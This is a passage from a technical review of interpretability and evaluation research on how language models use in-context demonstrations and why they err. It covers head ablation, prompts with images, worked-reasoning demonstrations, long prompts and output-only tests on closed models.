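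The main limitation for diagnosing errors is that Tao and colleagues mostly studied set-ups with at least 70% accuracy, so they located where a model forms right answers. In the less accurate set-ups they examined, at about 60% with two labels or 40% with four, the pattern was generally similar but fainter.

Tao and colleagues' method suggests a test for a single error. One could find a version of the film prompt that makes the model label the fifth review correctly, perhaps by replacing the fourth demonstration, and copy the model's state at the answer position from one layer of that run into the same layer of the failing run. If the answer changes to "positive", the failing prompt had kept the model from reaching the right answer by that layer. If it stays "negative", the fault is probably in the later layers, which may be reading "negative" directly from a demonstration. The choice of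 layer matters because a state copied too late already contains the word "positive" and changes the answer whatever the cause of the error. Layers 18 to 20 apply to Gemma-7B, so for any other model one first has to find the right range, using two sets of label words as Tao and colleagues did.

### Do the same heads matter on another task?

Jiao and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-4B separately on two tasks, guessing an operator and translating invented words. The tasks shared 10 of their 20 most susceptible heads, whose support for the right answer falls most when one demonstration is wrong. They shared only 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads, which attend to a demonstration and change their output when it is wrong. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the susceptible heads, which come late in the model, belong to a general mechanism and that the earlier vulnerability heads are more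 specific to the task.

Four shared heads out of 20 is still more than chance would give. Two random sets of 20 from Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads would share about 0.35 heads on average (20 × 20 / 1,152). Even if both sets came from the same ten layers, the average would be 1.25. Both kinds of head therefore overlap between tasks, but the late ones overlap much more.

The overlap may arise because some heads write strongly to the logits whatever the task, so their contributions have more room to fall when a demonstration is wrong. Checking whether the shared heads also have the largest contributions when every demonstration is correct would help rule this out.

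Masking heads is a stronger test than comparing rankings. Jiao and colleagues took the ten most susceptible heads from the word task and masked them on the operator task. Accuracy with one wrong demonstration rose by an average of 3.80% across their four models. The four models' results for masking ten heads chosen on the operator task itself average to a 3.2% rise, so the heads chosen on the word task worked at least as well.

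This could mean that the mechanism is general, or that masking these heads makes the models slightly better at the operator task for reasons unrelated to conflicting demonstrations. The results also vary widely between models. Qwen3-0.6B accounts for most of the 3.2%, so it may account for much of the cross-task average too.

### Prompts with images

Demonstrations can include images, and these make models less reliable at learning from them. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) gave models the same task in two forms. Each problem contained several objects, one with an unusual colour and one with an unusual shape, either in a picture or in a written description. The demonstrations showed whether to name the odd colour or the odd shape. With four demonstrations, accuracy was as follows:

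| | Text only | With images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 88.4% | 63.6% | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 91.4% | 72.9% | 18.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 89.7% | 78.8% | 10.9 |

The gap was smaller in the larger model of each family, although in Qwen2.5-VL this was partly because the larger model did worse on text.

Without demonstrations, the models scored 44% to 48% on images. Even a model that recognised every object perfectly would score only about 50% on average, because half the problems require colour and half shape, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. The models therefore recognised the objects in a single image quite well. Poor recognition alone is unlikely to explain the gap, unless several images in one prompt interfere with one another.

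Wang and Li sorted the errors into two types by reading the answers. If the odd colour was grey and the model wrote "star", it had used the wrong rule. If the odd shape was a star and the model wrote "square", it had used the right rule but chosen the wrong object. Both types were more common with images than with text. The distinction is useful because it requires only outputs, but it can't show whether a model that used the wrong rule misread the demonstrations or read them correctly and failed to apply them. A model that guesses between colour and shape will also name the right kind of feature half the time, so some errors of the second type may come from models that never learned the rule.

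Wang and Li measured attention to find out why images cause more errors. In the middle layers, the labels in the demonstrations attended mainly to the right object in their own image, even when the model answered wrongly. The answer position attended to those labels and objects only in later layers, after the labels' attention had spread out again. Wang and Li conclude that the model learns the rule in the middle layers but often fails to transfer it to the test item.

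The attention patterns don't establish this. The label "grey" may attend to a grey object because the word describes it, whether or not the model has inferred that the rule is about colour. The delay isn't in itself a sign of failure either, because in Wang and colleagues' account of text prompts, label words also collect information before the answer position reads it when the model answers correctly. The measurements fit the idea that prompts with images use the same kind of route as text, but they don't show where that route fails.

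Two interventions were meant to provide causal evidence. One spread attention evenly over the image tokens, which lowered accuracy to 45–53% in three models and to zero in Gemma-3 27B. Gemma scored well above zero without demonstrations, so the intervention must have damaged more than its use of demonstrations. If the intervention also covered the test image, it would have kept the models from finding the odd object there.

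The other intervention strengthened the answer position's attention to the regions that the demonstrations' labels had attended to in the middle layers. This raised accuracy on the colour-and-shape task by at most 1.1 points, or about three of the 290 test items. If failed transfer causes a gap of up to 25 points, this intervention closes little of it.

Evidence about internal routes also tends to come from smaller models than evidence about accuracy. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) measures accuracy in Qwen3-VL models of up to 235 billion parameters, but examines internals only in models of up to 32 billion. Its design is worth copying because it balances the labels in the demonstrations where possible and uses the same ten sets of demonstrations for every test item, so that a change in label frequency cannot be mistaken for learning.

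### Demonstrations that contain reasoning

When a demonstration contains a worked solution, the model can copy more than a label. *From Harm to Help* retrieved similar problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and put them before the test problem. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, one such demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. With so few problems, 6 points is about two problems. On GPQA Diamond, a larger set of science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Some of the models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, so an unfamiliar style of reasoning cannot fully explain the drop.

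The work divides the model's response into a reasoning trace and a final answer:

```
P(trace, answer | question, demos)
    = P(trace | question, demos) × P(answer | question, trace, demos)
```

This is a rule of probability that holds for any model, not a finding. It is still useful because the demonstrations appear in both factors and can be removed from the second. The model first writes its reasoning with the demonstrations in the prompt. The experimenter then deletes the demonstrations, keeps the question and the reasoning, and has the model write the answer. If the error disappears, the demonstrations affected the final answer directly. If it remains, it is probably already in the reasoning.

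In tests on two models, this raised accuracy above that of the ordinary one-demonstration prompt, but accuracy stayed below the level reached with no demonstrations. Some of the harm therefore seems to occur at the final answer, and the rest while the model reasons.

*From Harm to Help* describes two ways the reasoning goes wrong. In "semantic misleading", the model treats a similar problem as the same one and copies its steps. In "strategy transfer failure", it doesn't extract a useful method from the demonstration or doesn't apply it. The examples show that the two are hard to tell apart.

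The example of misleading concerns numbers divisible by 22 that are made from the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration, about a different problem with the same digits, had split them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions, which the paper presents as a mistake. If the number uses each digit once, however, the conclusion is correct, so the step did not cause an error even if the model copied it. The digits add up to 36, and the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11 for the number to be divisible by 11. The difference must also be even, because 36 is. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, but any four of these digits add up to at least 10, so the difference is zero and both sums are 18.

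In the paper's example of failed transfer, people sit in a row of chairs and nobody may have neighbours on both sides. The model instead assumed that no two people may sit next to each other. The paper attributes this error to the model's failure to adopt the demonstration's method of listing the forbidden combinations. But the demonstration was about forbidden pairs, so the model may have copied its rule, which would make this misleading transfer rather than failed transfer. Running the problem without the demonstration, and again with one about forbidden triples, would help distinguish the two explanations.

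The proposed remedy has the model compare the two problems, write down which methods carry over, and then solve the test problem without seeing the demonstration's solution. On AIME 2025, GPT-4.1's score rose from 34% without demonstrations to 48% with the remedy, and o1-mini's score rose by 2.7 points. These gains show that similar solutions need not be harmful. They are weaker evidence for the two diagnosed causes, because the model also gets several extra rounds of work on the problem, which could raise its score. Repeating the same steps with an unrelated demonstration would show how much of the gain comes from the extra work.

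Length is another possible cause. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%, in settings where demonstrations were already doing harm. The retrieved problems were ones the model sometimes failed, and their solutions were much longer. The paper attributes the drop to both the length of the context and distraction from the test problem, and it includes a comparison that uses fewer retrieved demonstrations so that the total length matches. When "more relevant" examples make a model worse, that comparison is worth running before blaming their content.

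### Prompts with many demonstrations

Models can now read prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, but most tracing experiments use four to forty. Liu found that doubling the number of identical labels to 16 left Pythia-1B's accuracy at 0%, compared with 65% for 16 balanced labels. Liu leaves open whether fixation would persist in much longer prompts, since earlier work found that many demonstrations can overcome biases from training. But adding demonstrations with the same label also adds evidence that the answer is always that label, so there is no reason to expect length alone to prevent fixation.

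Long prompts also change which methods are practical. With 512 demonstrations, leave-one-out takes 513 runs, and many of the scores may be too small to tell from noise. If a single demonstration causes the error, a binary search can find it in nine rounds by replacing half of the candidates with other correct examples that have the same labels, checking whether the error disappears, and continuing with the half that contains the cause.

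The search fails when the harm builds up gradually, as it did with Qiu and colleagues' edited reviews. Replacing either half may then correct the answer, or neither replacement may. Both halves are worth testing separately in the first round, because if each replacement corrects the answer, the error needs contributions from both halves and no single demonstration causes it.

### Models that outsiders can only query

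Interchange experiments, attention blocking and head ablation all require access to a model's internal states. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they could test only open models, and that their findings may not hold for the best closed ones. Someone with access only to a closed model's outputs cannot show which attention links or heads produced an error.

Much of the earlier work remains possible. One can compare runs with no demonstrations, the original demonstrations and altered ones, try other test items to look for label bias, and remove or replace each demonstration. Swapping the label words throughout the prompt shows how much the model relies on their usual meaning. One can also delete a phrase such as "money back" from a demonstration, but this removes both its direct and indirect effects on the answer, which attention blocking can separate.

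The separation is harder to obtain. If the service doesn't report probabilities, one can estimate it by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If 40 of 100 answers are "positive" and the rest are "negative", the estimated separation is log(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. If all 100 are "negative", the probability of "positive" is probably below 3%. The separation is then probably below about −3.5, but 100 runs are too few to distinguish −4 from −10.

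Sampling error also limits which effects leave-one-out can detect. In the invented scores for the film prompt, removing the fourth demonstration raised P(positive) from 0.40 to 0.62, and 100 samples of each prompt would usually reveal a difference that large. Removing the second raised it only to 0.44. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 1,200 samples of each prompt.

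The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also matters. The model divides its logits by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.5 the separation estimated from samples is twice the true one. No such simple correction exists for a model that reasons before it answers, because the temperature also changes the reasoning. Counting final answers is still informative for such a model, because the count averages over the reasoning traces it might write. A user can remove the demonstrations after the reasoning only if the service shows the full trace and lets the user supply it again.

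*Pigeonholing* (2026) is an example of a test that uses outputs alone. It placed wrong answers in the earlier turns of a conversation, or an error in the user's message, and had models attempt each problem 50 times. These are not labelled demonstrations, but they test a similar weakness. The work then asked whether the problems a model solved most reliably without the error were also the ones it solved most reliably with it, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order:

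| | Errors in earlier answers | Error by the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.73 | 0.70 |

For GPT-4.1, neither correlation was statistically significant, so its reliability on a problem was a poor predictor of whether an error would mislead it. Reliability was a much better predictor for the other two models. The correlations don't measure how much the errors lowered accuracy. A correlation would be 1 even if accuracy on three problems fell from 90%, 80% and 70% to 30%, 20% and 10%.

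Researchers can use an open model to form hypotheses about a closed one if both make the same error on the same prompt. If patching in the open model points to the label word of the fourth demonstration, they can change that demonstration in the closed model's prompt and check whether its answer changes as the open model's does, for both good and bad reviews. A match supports the claim that the same demonstration misleads both models, but it doesn't show whether the same internal mechanism produces the error in each.
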